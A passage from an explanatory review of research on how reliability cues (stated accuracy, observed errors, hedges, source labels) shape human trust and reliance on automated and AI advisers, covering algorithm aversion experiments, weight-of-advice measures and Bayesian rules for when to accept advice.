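# How signs of reliability change trust in AI, among people and among language models

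## Trust, reliance and signs of reliability

People usually ask an AI system about things they don't know, so they can seldom check its answers. They judge them by signs such as an accuracy figure advertised by the maker, a mistake they have seen the system make, an opening like "I'm not sure, but", or a warning about mistakes at the foot of the screen. Each of these is a reliability cue, a sign, true or false, of how often a system or source is right.

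Research on how people respond to such cues began with autopilots and factory controls, then moved to forecasting algorithms and later to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which produce text in response to a prompt. Researchers now also run these experiments on language models themselves. For example, they can write in the prompt that a source is wrong one time in five and see whether the model's answer changes. It is fairly easy to show that a cue changes behaviour, but showing that the change was an improvement requires some definitions and a little arithmetic.

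### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, and most later work uses this distinction. People trust a system to the extent that they expect it to be right or helpful when they cannot be sure of it and have something to lose. They rely on it when they accept or act on what it says. Lee and See wrote that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves, or may distrust a system and have no choice but to use it.

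People's trust in a system and their reliance on it may not match how good the system is. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty automated navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. This is over-reliance, which means accepting a system's wrong answers. Lee and See also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. This is under-reliance, which means rejecting a system's right answers. Appropriate reliance is accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones. Nobody can do that every time without already knowing the answers, so it is an ideal to measure actual reliance against.

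Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found that people's reliance on an automated aid shifted with its accuracy, while their reported trust did not. The 80 participants looked at images of blue and orange squares in a 51 to 49 split and judged which colour had the majority. The aid then gave its own answer, and participants could change theirs. For half of them, the aid's accuracy rose from 50%, which is chance, to 100% over six blocks of 50 trials; for the other half, it fell from 100% to 50%. Every ten trials, participants rated how far they could trust the aid, and these ratings stayed flat in both groups. Participants switched to the aid's answer slightly more often over time when its accuracy rose and slightly less often when it fell, a change of two or three percentage points a block. Neither trend was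 significant alone, but the difference between the groups clearly was.

Signs of reliability can also change people's trust more than their behaviour. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that varied a system's reliability, and found that better reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as actual use. They also found that people's trust in automation correlated only weakly with how much they depended on it. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries trusted AI advisors less than human ones on moral questions, but still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, distinguish whether a system deserves trust, whether people perceive that it does, whether they trust it,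 and whether they act on it. A questionnaire about trust is poor evidence of how people act.

### Kinds of reliability cue

The most explicit cue is stated accuracy, the share of a source's answers that people are told are correct. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) used this cue in an experiment reported in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. In it, 377 Americans judged whether people in photographs were over 21 and received an AI recommendation after each first guess. About half the participants read beforehand how accurate the AI was overall and how often it gave each recommendation for people over and under 21. The rest received no such information.

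Observed accuracy is the share of correct answers that a person sees the source achieve. It usually depends on feedback, meaning that the person sees the correct answer after each decision. Without feedback, people miss errors unless they already know enough to spot them. A short track record is weak evidence of accuracy. For example, eight correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy of 55% or 95%.

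Some cues apply to a single answer, such as a confidence percentage or a hedge, meaning wording that marks the answer as uncertain. Because these cues vary from one answer to the next, they can in principle help people tell good answers from bad ones, provided the system hedges more when it is wrong. A general warning that the system makes mistakes cannot do this, because it is the same for every answer. Unless it prompts people to check, it can only change how willing they are to accept answers overall.

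The last kind of sign is a label that identifies the source of advice, such as an algorithm, a doctor or another user. A label doesn't include a number, so people rely on what they already believe about machines and experts. Sometimes this leads to algorithm aversion, where people prefer a human's judgement to an algorithm's that is at least as good. It can also lead to algorithm appreciation, where people give the same advice more weight when it is attributed to an algorithm. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, treats both as responses to context rather than fixed traits.

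Real chatbot answers mix these cues. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) covers 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. The chatbot's answer invoked research, experts or another outside authority in 31.9% of them, and included a written-out web address in 1.33%. Users asked for support or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time. Otherwise they carried on, though some may have checked elsewhere, which a transcript does not record. Biswas and Lin stress that a hedge or a confident tone does not establish whether an answer is correct. A link only gives the user something to inspect.

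### How experimenters measure reliance

In the usual experiment, a person answers alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. The first answer matters because people can agree with advice without relying on it, if they would have given the same answer anyway. Many experimenters therefore look only at cases where the first answer differs from the advice, and report how often the person switches to the advised answer. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, likewise define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree.

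When the answer is a number, people can go part of the way. The weight of advice records how far:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose you guess that a tower is 40 metres tall, an adviser says 60, and you settle on 45. You moved 5 metres out of a possible 20, so the weight you gave the advice is 0.25. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. Splitting the difference gives 0.5, which is sensible if you and the adviser are equally good and make unrelated errors. When the advice equals your first estimate, the measure is undefined and experimenters have to drop the case.

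Neither the switching rate nor the weight of advice accounts for whether the advice was correct, so experimenters have to count right and wrong advice separately. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten datasets covering more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person, the person adopted its answer 34% of the time if the AI was right and rejected its answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong.

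Participants rejected wrong advice 80% of the time, but they also rejected right advice 66% of the time, so the 80% alone is weak evidence of good judgement. They mostly kept their first answer. The gap between the 34% of right answers they adopted and the 20% of wrong ones shows how well they could tell good advice from bad. The AI was right in roughly 62% of the disagreements, so participants would have been right that often if they had always accepted its answer. By these figures, they ended up right in about 52%.

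People can fall short in this way by accepting too little advice overall or by accepting it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate the two faults by comparing each participant with a hypothetical rational decision-maker who must accept advice just as often but chooses the cases where it helps most. The gap between this decision-maker's score and that of a rational one with no such limit is the loss due to the amount of reliance. Any further loss in the participant's own score comes from failing to tell when advice would help. Berger and colleagues used a different model and found both faults in their data.

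Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. They also note that 20 of their 22 studies tested lay people or crowd workers, so most of what the field knows about appropriate reliance concerns novices.

### When accepting the advice is the better bet

Nobody can accept only the right answers, so a fair standard compares a person's decision with what they should have done given what they knew. In the simplest case, a question has two possible answers, A and B, and both mistakes are equally bad. The source is equally likely to be right whichever answer is true and whether or not you are right. You are 70% sure of A, but the source, which is right 80% of the time, gives B.

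Of 100 questions like this one, A would be correct in 70 and B in 30. The source would correctly answer B in 80% of the 30, or 24 questions, and wrongly answer B in 20% of the 70, or 14 questions. Of its 38 B answers, 24 (63%) would be correct, so when the source answers B, switching from A to B is the better choice.

If the source is right only 60% of the time, it will correctly say B in 18 cases out of 100 and wrongly say B in 28, so B is 39% likely when the source says B. The advice should lower your confidence in A from 70% to 61%, but it shouldn't change your answer.

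In general, if *p* is your confidence in A and *r* is the source's reliability, Bayes' rule gives

probability of B = (1 − *p*)*r* / [(1 − *p*)*r* + *p*(1 − *r*)]

This exceeds one half exactly when (1 − *p*)*r* > *p*(1 − *r*), which simplifies to *r* > *p*. It therefore makes sense to accept the advice when the source's reliability exceeds your confidence in your own answer. The calculation is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). On that scale, a piece of evidence adds a fixed amount whatever the starting probability, so a source that is right 80% of the time always shifts the log-odds by the same amount towards the answer it gives.

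Someone who always followed the 80% source would be right 80% of the time. The rule improves on this because people keep their own answer on questions where their confidence is above 80%, even though the source is better on average.

The formula should use the AI's reliability on the particular answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) works out the rule for an AI that reports a confidence score. A person should follow the AI when its score is above the point at which it becomes more accurate than they are, and otherwise keep their own answer. For example, an AI that is right 80% of the time overall might be right 95% of the time when its score is high and 55% when it is low. Someone who is 70% sure of their own answer should then follow the AI only when its score is high.

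The rule can fail or need adjusting for several reasons, the most obvious being unequal stakes. Suppose B is "this is a tumour". With the 60% source, B is only 39% likely, but a doctor should still act on it if missing a tumour is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

Shared errors are harder to deal with, because hard questions tend to be hard for everyone. In Berger and colleagues' data, when the AI was wrong and one person was right, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer agreed with the first only 47% of the time. A source may therefore be less accurate than its average on exactly the questions that leave you unsure. If the 80% source is right on only 65% of those, A is still the better choice. Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence. If you are 70% likely to be right, agreement from an independent 80% source raises that to 90%, but agreement from a source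 that errs only on questions you also get wrong raises it to 78%.

The rule also assumes that your confidence matches your accuracy. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) prepared for a later experiment by having 90 students answer 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They had chosen questions that people find hard. The students' average confidence was 64%, but their average accuracy was 47%. Under the rule, a student who is 64% sure should reject a source that is right 60% of the time, but the typical student would have done better on these questions by accepting it.

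*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker whose evaluator can see when they rely on the AI and marks them down for it. The penalty lowers the confidence cutoff below which the worker switches to the AI's answer. If the penalty is worth 15 percentage points of accuracy, the worker switches to an AI that is 80% accurate only when they are less than 65% sure of their own answer. A worker who is 70% sure of A keeps that answer, although switching would make them more accurate. The formula covers only two options. With four, the AI can be wrong in three ways, so the calculation changes.

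The main difficulty is that people often do not know *r*. Kovach and colleagues point out that there is no single correct Bayesian answer, without further assumptions, for people who have not been told how a source produces its recommendations. Even so, their participants' behaviour is hard to reconcile with the simple formula. Under the formula, a person who is 99% sure of A and hears B from a source that is right 80% of the time should raise B from 1% to about 4%, while a person who is 70% sure of A should raise B from 30% to 63%. The participants instead moved furthest, on average, when the AI contradicted a near-certain guess, and less when they had been undecided. This was true whether or not they had read the AI's accuracy figures.

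## Forecasters who dropped an algorithm after seeing it err

People who have no accuracy figure for a system can still watch it work, and they will eventually see it make a mistake. One mistake is weak evidence, because every forecaster makes some. It is more useful to compare the system's errors with those of whoever would do the job instead. In a well-known set of experiments, people gave up on an algorithm after seeing it err, even though the human alternative erred more. Researchers still disagree about how general this reaction is and whether it is unreasonable.

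### An aid for spotting soldiers

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues ran three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students judged whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After watching it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids.

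Some students also received an explanation of why the aid might err, which restored their trust. They also relied on the aid more, including when they shouldn't have. Such an explanation could in principle help people decide which answers to reject. If you know that an aid confuses bushes with soldiers, you can discount its answer on a slide with bushes. But the explanation doesn't show how often the aid is wrong, so it is no reason to rely more on a poor aid. The students seem to have taken it as general reassurance.

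These students had an aid to supplement their own eyesight. The studies did not test whether people would abandon a good machine for a worse human forecaster.

### Five studies of forecasters

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether people drop an algorithm after seeing it err, and gave the phenomenon its name. In each of their five studies, participants looked at real data and then chose whether an algorithm's or a person's forecasts would determine their pay. The algorithm was a statistical formula fitted to past cases, using the same information participants had.

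In Study 1, 361 people in a laboratory at the Wharton School acted as admissions officers for a business school. They read details about each applicant, such as test scores, work experience and essay quality, and forecast how well the applicant had gone on to do, as a percentile of the class. Before the paid forecasts, some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each one. Others saw the algorithm's 15 forecasts and the true results, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Participants then had to choose whether to be paid for all ten of their own forecasts in the next round or all ten of the algorithm's, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result.

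Studies 3a and 3b, with 410 and 1,036 online participants, used a different task. Participants forecast a US state's rank, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers. They made ten practice forecasts and then one paid forecast. Study 3b repeated 3a with a larger sample because the researchers had seen some weaker results in similar studies.

Two reanalyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* for Study 1 and *Reproducing the original findings* for Study 3b, give the number of people who chose the algorithm:

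| What participants had seen | Study 1 | Study 3b |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The algorithm's forecasts | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Seeing the algorithm perform reduced the share of people who chose it from 64% to 24% in Study 1 and from 57% to 43% in Study 3b. Seeing their own errors had no detectable effect on people's choices.

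The algorithm outperformed participants in every condition of every study. Participants' errors were 15 to 29% larger than the algorithm's when forecasting students' success, and nearly twice as large when ranking states. In Study 1, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 using the algorithm's forecasts and $1.38 using their own.

All 206 participants in Study 2 saw both records, and the team paid them under three different schemes. The aversion appeared under all three. It was strongest when a forecast within 20 percentiles of the actual result earned a dollar, apparently because the easier target made people more confident in themselves.

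In Study 4, 354 people chose between the algorithm and a stranger who had taken part in Study 1. People who had seen the algorithm perform were again less likely to choose it, so attachment to one's own forecasts cannot be the whole explanation. It may be part of the explanation, since people chose the algorithm over a stranger more often than others had chosen it over themselves.

### How much confidence each error cost

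Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In Study 1, people who had not seen the algorithm perform gave it about 3.1, and people who had seen it gave it about 2.6. Their confidence in themselves was about 2.6 whether or not they had seen their own errors. In Study 3b, confidence in the algorithm similarly fell from about 3.7 to 3.35, while participants' confidence in themselves stayed near 2.9.

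Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. Their design supports this only indirectly, because no participant saw the two forecasters make identical mistakes. The algorithm's errors were smaller on average, but seeing them reduced participants' confidence more than seeing the human's errors did.

Two fairly innocent reasons might explain why participants lost more confidence in the algorithm than in themselves. Their confidence in the algorithm started higher, so it had further to fall. They also knew themselves much better than they knew the algorithm, and 15 forecasts should change your opinion of a stranger more than your opinion of yourself. Study 4 fits the second reason quite well. The human forecaster in that study was a stranger, and confidence in that person fell from 3.11 to 2.79 after participants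 saw their errors. Confidence in the algorithm fell from 3.30 to 2.86 after participants saw its errors, which is not a much larger drop.

Neither reason explains the choices, though. In Study 1, people who had seen the algorithm perform were about equally confident in it and in themselves, yet three quarters of them, rather than about half, chose themselves. Across the five studies, most people who gave both forecasters the same rating bet on the human, and those who had seen the algorithm perform were more likely to do so.

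### Perfection, learning and control

One common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect and give up on them when they aren't. Control participants in Study 3b did expect too much of the algorithm. They guessed that it would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They also overestimated themselves, guessing that they would get 17 right when people managed about 2.

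But participants in Study 3a who had watched the algorithm did not report being disappointed. They rated its performance almost exactly at the midpoint between "much worse" and "much better" than they had expected. In every condition where the team asked, participants also thought the algorithm was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. This contradicts an older version of the explanation, which holds that people think only a human can be perfect because a formula is bound to err. Even among people in Study 3b who thought the algorithm was more likely to be perfect, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

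Another explanation is that people think algorithms cannot learn, so they expect an algorithm that errs to keep erring, but think a person might do better next time. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, told 200 people that either a psychologist or an algorithm had judged personality traits correctly 80% of the time. On seven-point scales, participants rated the psychologist higher than the algorithm on ability to learn from mistakes (5.8 versus 4.5) and slightly higher on trust (5.0 versus 4.6).

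The team then tested another 400 people and showed some of them a record of the forecaster improving over time. The forecaster had been right 60% of the time over its first three months, 70% over its first six and 80% over its first year. Trust in the algorithm rose from 4.5 to 5.0, the same as trust in the psychologist, which did not change.

Reich and colleagues interpret this as the correction of a mistaken belief about algorithms, but the improving record was also better than the constant one. If the workload was steady, a forecaster with those running averages must have been right 80% of the time in months four to six and 90% of the time in the second half of the year. Someone choosing a forecaster for next month should prefer that forecaster to one that was consistently right 80% of the time. The extra trust in the algorithm was therefore justified, and it is odd that people did not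 also trust the psychologist more after the same improvement.

The 2015 participants thought that humans were better than algorithms at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and this belief may well have influenced them. It would have been a poor reason to choose their own forecasts, because practice with feedback had not made people noticeably better at either task. In Study 1, people who practised alongside the algorithm were off by 26.7 percentiles on average, and participants as a whole were off by 26.6 when money was at stake. In Study 3b, both figures were 8.3 ranks.

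People may also dislike giving up control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) by letting some participants adjust an algorithm's forecasts. The 288 people in the first study forecast school students' percentiles on a maths test, and all knew that the algorithm was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among those who had to use either its unchanged forecasts or only their own, 32% chose the algorithm. The share was 76% among those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could completely overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

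People were more likely to choose an algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. In a later study with 816 people, 47% chose an algorithm they could not adjust. The share rose to 71% when they could change its forecasts by up to 5 or 10 percentiles, and to 68% when the limit was 2. A change of 2 percentiles can barely affect a forecast that is typically off by 17.5, so participants seem to have wanted some say in the result more than the power to fix large errors. People who chose the algorithm didn't use all the freedom they had, and those allowed 10 percentiles moved its forecasts by about 5.

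These results show that control makes algorithms more attractive, but they do not explain the main finding of the 2015 experiment. All four groups in that experiment faced the same all-or-nothing choice, so a dislike of giving up control should have affected them equally. It could explain the difference between groups only if seeing errors makes people want control more. The fourth adjustment study, with 818 people, gives some support to this idea. Participants used the algorithm for ten forecasts, then learned how well they had done. Those who had been able to adjust it were more tolerant of errors and more likely to choose it again.

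### Was it a mistake to drop the algorithm?

The case against the participants who bet on themselves has four premises:

1. They wanted to earn as much as they could.
2. The algorithm would have earned them more.
3. They had good evidence of this when they chose.
4. They had no way to use the algorithm only where it was better than they were.

If all four claims are true, the participants should have chosen the algorithm. We can be confident in the second because the experimenters could check it. The fourth is true by design, since each person made one choice that covered every paid forecast. Critics can question only what the participants knew and what they wanted.

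The people who had seen only the algorithm's forecasts had watched it make errors without seeing how anyone else would have done. On average, they estimated that it came within 5 percentiles of the truth 28% of the time and that they would do so 33% of the time, which made betting on themselves seem the better choice. The true rates were about 18% for the algorithm and 14% for them. Their estimate for the algorithm was closer to the truth than the control group's 47%, but they made a worse choice because they still greatly overestimated themselves.

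*Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, a later series of experiments, supports this reading. Participants who learned that an AI and a human forecaster had made equally large errors did not abandon the AI. Participants turned away from the AI when its error was larger than they expected from a human, rather than larger than they expected from an AI. The paper describes this as fairly rational updating about which forecaster is better.

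This defence is weaker for people who saw both their own record and the algorithm's. Fifteen forecasts are a small sample, and the algorithm's advantage in Study 1 was modest. Its average error was smaller than the participant's for 61 of the 90 people who saw both. The other 29 had some reason to back themselves, and the published test statistics imply that only 2 of them chose the algorithm. But the statistics also imply that only 19 of the 61 who saw it do better (31%) chose it, compared with 64% of those who had never seen it perform. In Study 3b, where the algorithm's advantage was much larger, 230 of 255 people saw it do better, and 103 of them (45%) chose it, compared with 57% of those who had never seen it perform.

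Participants did respond to who had done better, but they started out too unfavourable to the algorithm. In two studies, most people who saw both records bet on themselves, even though on average they expected the algorithm to do better. In Study 1, they estimated that the algorithm would come within 5 percentiles of the right answer 37% of the time and that they would do so 32% of the time, yet 77% bet on themselves. In Study 3b, they expected the algorithm to be off by 6.5 ranks and themselves by 8.3, and 58% bet on themselves. These averages may hide a lot of variation between people, and the Study 1 participants gave their estimates after choosing. Even so, the choices are hard to explain as sensible updating. The evidence is weaker in Study 3a, where the drop in choosing the algorithm among people who had seen it do better was not statistically significant.

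The other defence of the participants' choice is that they wanted something besides the highest average pay. Later work by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, which Chicago Booth describes in *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, suggests that people will accept a higher risk of very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones. Human forecasters can seem to offer this because they are more erratic. The preference is coherent, but it doesn't justify the choice in Study 3b, where participants thought the algorithm was more likely to be exactly right and less likely to be badly wrong.

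Some people may enjoy backing their own judgement. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, list a desire for agency first among the causes of aversion. Betting on themselves cost participants in Study 1 an average of 40 cents, and someone happy to pay that much to use their own forecasts has made no error. This defence is harder to apply to Study 4, where participants chose between two outside forecasters and still moved away from the algorithm after seeing it perform. It also does not apply when the forecast affects someone else, such as a patient.

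Sunstein and Gaffe point out that people use "algorithm aversion" whether the algorithm is better than the human, worse, or nobody knows which is better. Preferring the human looks like a mistake only when the algorithm is better, and even then someone might have a good reason to trust a person in a particular case. The 2015 experiments were unusual because the researchers knew which forecaster was better and had ruled out choosing case by case. When a doctor rejects a diagnostic tool after two bad calls, often nobody knows whether the doctor or the tool is better. The tool's published accuracy may not hold for that doctor's patients, and the two errors could be the first sign of this.

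### People who prefer algorithms

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported six experiments with the opposite result. Participants revising their own estimates gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This was true of estimates about a visual stimulus and of forecasts about song popularity and romantic attraction. Researchers who were asked to predict the result expected people to prefer human advice.

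The two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest. Participants in Logg's experiments had not watched the algorithm make mistakes, and most of the 2015 participants who had not seen the algorithm perform chose it too. In both cases, people began with a fairly good opinion of algorithms. The method also matters, because someone taking advice can move partway towards it, while the 2015 participants had to give up their own estimates to use the algorithm's. Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for the algorithm's estimate was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate than when it was another adviser's.

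*Not So Averse After All*, a study of managerial forecasting, objects that the standard test can't distinguish distrust of algorithms from reluctance to discard one's own work. The test asks people to give up their own forecast for an algorithm's, which is usually better, and either motive could lead them to refuse.

Logg and colleagues also found that people who forecast for a living gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. Ignoring the advice might have been reasonable if it had been worse than their own judgement.

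Trust in algorithms also depends on the task. Reich and colleagues asked people whom they would trust on a scale from 0 (a human expert) to 100 (an algorithm). The average was 34 for recommending medical treatment and 26 for predicting personality. People preferred the human for both tasks but were more open to the algorithm for medical treatment, which seemed more objective.

Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile the whole literature by pooling 442 effects from 163 studies in a meta-analysis. They found that people prefer AI when they both think it more capable than a human at the task and see no need to tailor the decision to an individual. When either condition is missing, people tend to prefer a human. Appreciation was also stronger for physical robots than for algorithms without a body. These findings fit Irlenbusch's view that aversion and appreciation depend on context.

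The condition about tailoring may help to explain why the aversion in the 2015 experiments was so much larger for forecasts about students than for forecasts about airline passengers. Participants thought humans were better than the algorithm at treating each student individually, whereas online participants in Study 3b thought the algorithm was better at treating each state individually. This explanation is tentative because the two tasks also differed in the size of the algorithm's advantage, the number of paid forecasts and the people who took part. Qin's account also explains little about errors, because it predicts which forecaster people will prefer given how capable they think each one is, while the 2015 experiments concern how people revise that opinion.

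### Replications and remedies

Two reanalyses of the original data reproduced the choice rates and the figures for pay and accuracy. Few people have repeated the experiment with new participants, which is a stronger test. *Replication report resources*, a guide for students planning such a study, lists only one published replication, Jung and Seiter's (2021) repeat of Study 3b. They found an effect similar to the original drop of about 14 percentage points. The guide lists no published replication of the 40-point drop in Study 1, so 14 points is the safer figure to remember. Researchers have since put a version of the same choice to language models.

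Experiments with other designs have had mixed results. In *Understanding algorithm aversion*, Prahl and Van Swol did not find that people generally use human advice more than automated advice, but bad advice did reduce people's use of the automated adviser more than their use of the human one, as in the 2015 result. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller followed 87 people through successive forecasts that included bad advice from an otherwise good adviser. They did not confirm the aversion, but with so few people split between groups, they could easily have missed an effect of 14 points.

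Longer experience may reduce the problem. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, participants predicted the direction of a share price over 40 periods, with regular feedback and payment for accuracy. According to a summary in *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information*, they became better at judging the limits of their own ability and used the algorithm more often. This is consistent with the beliefs of the 2015 participants, who lowered their estimates of the algorithm after practice but still greatly overrated themselves. Ten or 15 forecasts may be enough to show people an algorithm's flaws without correcting their overconfidence.

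Capogrosso and colleagues (2025) pooled 89 effects from 32 studies of attempts to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect size was 0.23, but it was 0.55 for remedies that changed the environment in which people and algorithms interact.

Getting people to use an algorithm more does not necessarily make them more accurate. In the second study of adjustable forecasts, 1,040 people ranked states by number of airline passengers. The option to overrule 10 of the algorithm's 20 forecasts raised the share who chose the algorithm from 47% to 77%, but the group with this option was no more accurate than the group without it, because many of them chose the algorithm and then replaced its forecasts with worse ones. People who saw every forecast and could use it as they liked, without being asked to commit to the algorithm, made smaller errors than either group.

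## Accuracy stated in advance against accuracy seen in use

In the forecasting experiments, people judged the algorithm by watching it. Users of real systems often have a published accuracy figure as well, which may differ from the accuracy they see. Developers measure accuracy on test cases, which may be easier than a user's own cases or different in other ways. A user who sees a "90% accurate" system get half its answers wrong has to decide how to weigh the published figure against their own experience.

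### Predicting second dates

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) gave people both kinds of evidence in turn. American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read about the two people on each of 40 real speed dates and how one had rated the other. Each time, they predicted whether the rater wanted a second date, then saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

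The first experiment had 1,994 participants. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy. Others read that it had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large data set, and saw a reminder beside every prediction. These figures were true, because the team had built four models with those accuracies on 500 test cases. The team then chose 40 dates for which all four models made the same predictions, so that everyone got the same advice and only the stated accuracy differed.

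After 20 dates, a screen showed participants their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%. They then did the other 20 dates, where the model was again right 80% of the time. They got no feedback on individual dates, so they saw only a summary of the model's accuracy on cases they had just worked through, and never saw it make a particular mistake.

Yin and colleagues measured how often people's final answers agreed with the model and how often people switched to its answer after first disagreeing. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) summarises the results from before the feedback screen. Without a stated accuracy, people agreed with the model on about 75% of dates and switched in about 30% of disagreements. Stated accuracies of 60% and 70% made no difference, while 90% and 95% raised agreement to about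 80%. Most of the 75% agreement was not reliance, because given the switching rate, people must have agreed with the model from the start on about 64 dates in 100 and switched on about 11 of the other 36.

The stated figure had a much weaker effect after the feedback screen. This table gives the share of the variation between participants that it explained:

| Measure | Before feedback | After feedback |
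|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Switching to the model's answer | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Self-reported trust, from 1 to 10 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

All these effects were statistically significant, but even the largest was modest. The trust ratings are the weakest evidence, because participants gave both ratings at the end, when the feedback could have changed how they remembered the first half. Paying some participants ten cents for each correct answer had no detectable effect.

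A second experiment, with 757 people, used stated accuracies of 60% and 90% and observed accuracies of 55% and 100%. The stated accuracy still affected how often people followed the model after they saw it score 100%, but no longer had a detectable effect after they saw it score 55%.

The third experiment tested the effect of observed accuracy directly. Its 1,042 participants read that the model was 50% or 90% accurate, then saw it score 55%, 80% or 100% in the first half. Everyone got the same predictions in the second half. People followed the model more if it had scored higher, whichever figure they had read. The stated figure also mattered at every level of observed accuracy, including 55%. Yin and colleagues suspect that the second experiment missed this effect because 60% and 90% are closer together than 50% and 90%.

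How often people agree with a model or switch to its answer doesn't show whether their reliance was appropriate, and Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only these things from their review. But in the first speed-dating experiment, only 68 of the 1,994 participants were as accurate as the model in the first half. Nearly everyone would have done better by accepting all of its answers, so following it more was generally an improvement.

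### How much a stated figure should count

As an illustration, suppose that you treat a stated accuracy of 90% as if you had already seen the system answer 20 questions and get 18 right. You then watch it get 5 right out of 10. You now have 23 right answers out of 30, so your estimate falls to 77%. Ten observations have moved you a third of the way from 90% to 50%, because they make up a third of your evidence. In general,

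estimate = (*n* × stated accuracy + right answers seen) / (*n* + answers seen)

where *n* is the number of past trials that you think the stated figure is worth. The more answers you see, the less the stated figure matters. With *n* = 20, people who see a model get 16 out of 20 right should end up at 85% if they had read 90%, and at 70% if they had read 60%. A gap of 30 percentage points shrinks to 15.

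The participants' behaviour was close to this. The falls in the table imply that the effect of the stated figure shrank to between 40% and 47% of its original size, assuming that people's tendency to follow the model rises steadily with how accurate they believe it is, and that people varied as much after the feedback as before. By this rough calculation, participants treated the stated figure as worth about 13 to 18 trials, which suggests they gave it about as much weight as 20 cases of their own.

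By one standard, participants gave the stated accuracy far too little weight. The team had measured the models' accuracy on 500 cases, and participants knew that the data set was large. If the new dates were just like the old ones, the stated accuracy should have counted for as much as about 500 observed cases (*n* ≈ 500), and seeing 16 right out of 20 should have lowered an estimate of 90% only to 89.6%.

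A smaller *n* can be justified because the new dates might differ from the old ones. A figure from 500 cases is precise about those cases but may not apply to others. It didn't apply in this experiment, because the team had selected the dates to give 80% accuracy, so the observed figure was the better guide to the second half. Yin and colleagues consider heavy reliance on experience desirable when test data and real use differ a lot, but warn that a poor start can make people distrust an accurate model.

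Experience can also show whether a stated figure applies. A model that is 90% accurate has about a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer right out of 20, so a score of 80% is little evidence against that figure. Its chance of getting 11 or fewer right is less than one in 10,000, so someone who sees a score of 55% should conclude that the figure does not describe the cases in front of them, and should mostly ignore it. A stated 60%, however, is compatible with a score of 55%. This may be another reason why stated accuracies of 60% and 90% had similar effects once people had seen the model score 55%.

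### Comparing the model with yourself

All the groups in the first experiment agreed with the model more after the feedback screen, including people who had read that it was 95% accurate and then learned that it had scored 80%. They also learned their own score, which helps explain the increase.

An exploratory analysis by Yin and colleagues suggests that people compared the model's observed accuracy with their own. In the groups told that the model was 60% accurate, 146 people scored above 60% but below the model's observed 80%. After the feedback, they switched to its answer more often, by 15 percentage points among those on flat pay and 11 among those with a bonus. If they had compared their own score with the stated figure, they should have followed the model less. If people had compared the model's observed accuracy with the stated figure, those who had read 90% or 95% should also have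 followed it less.

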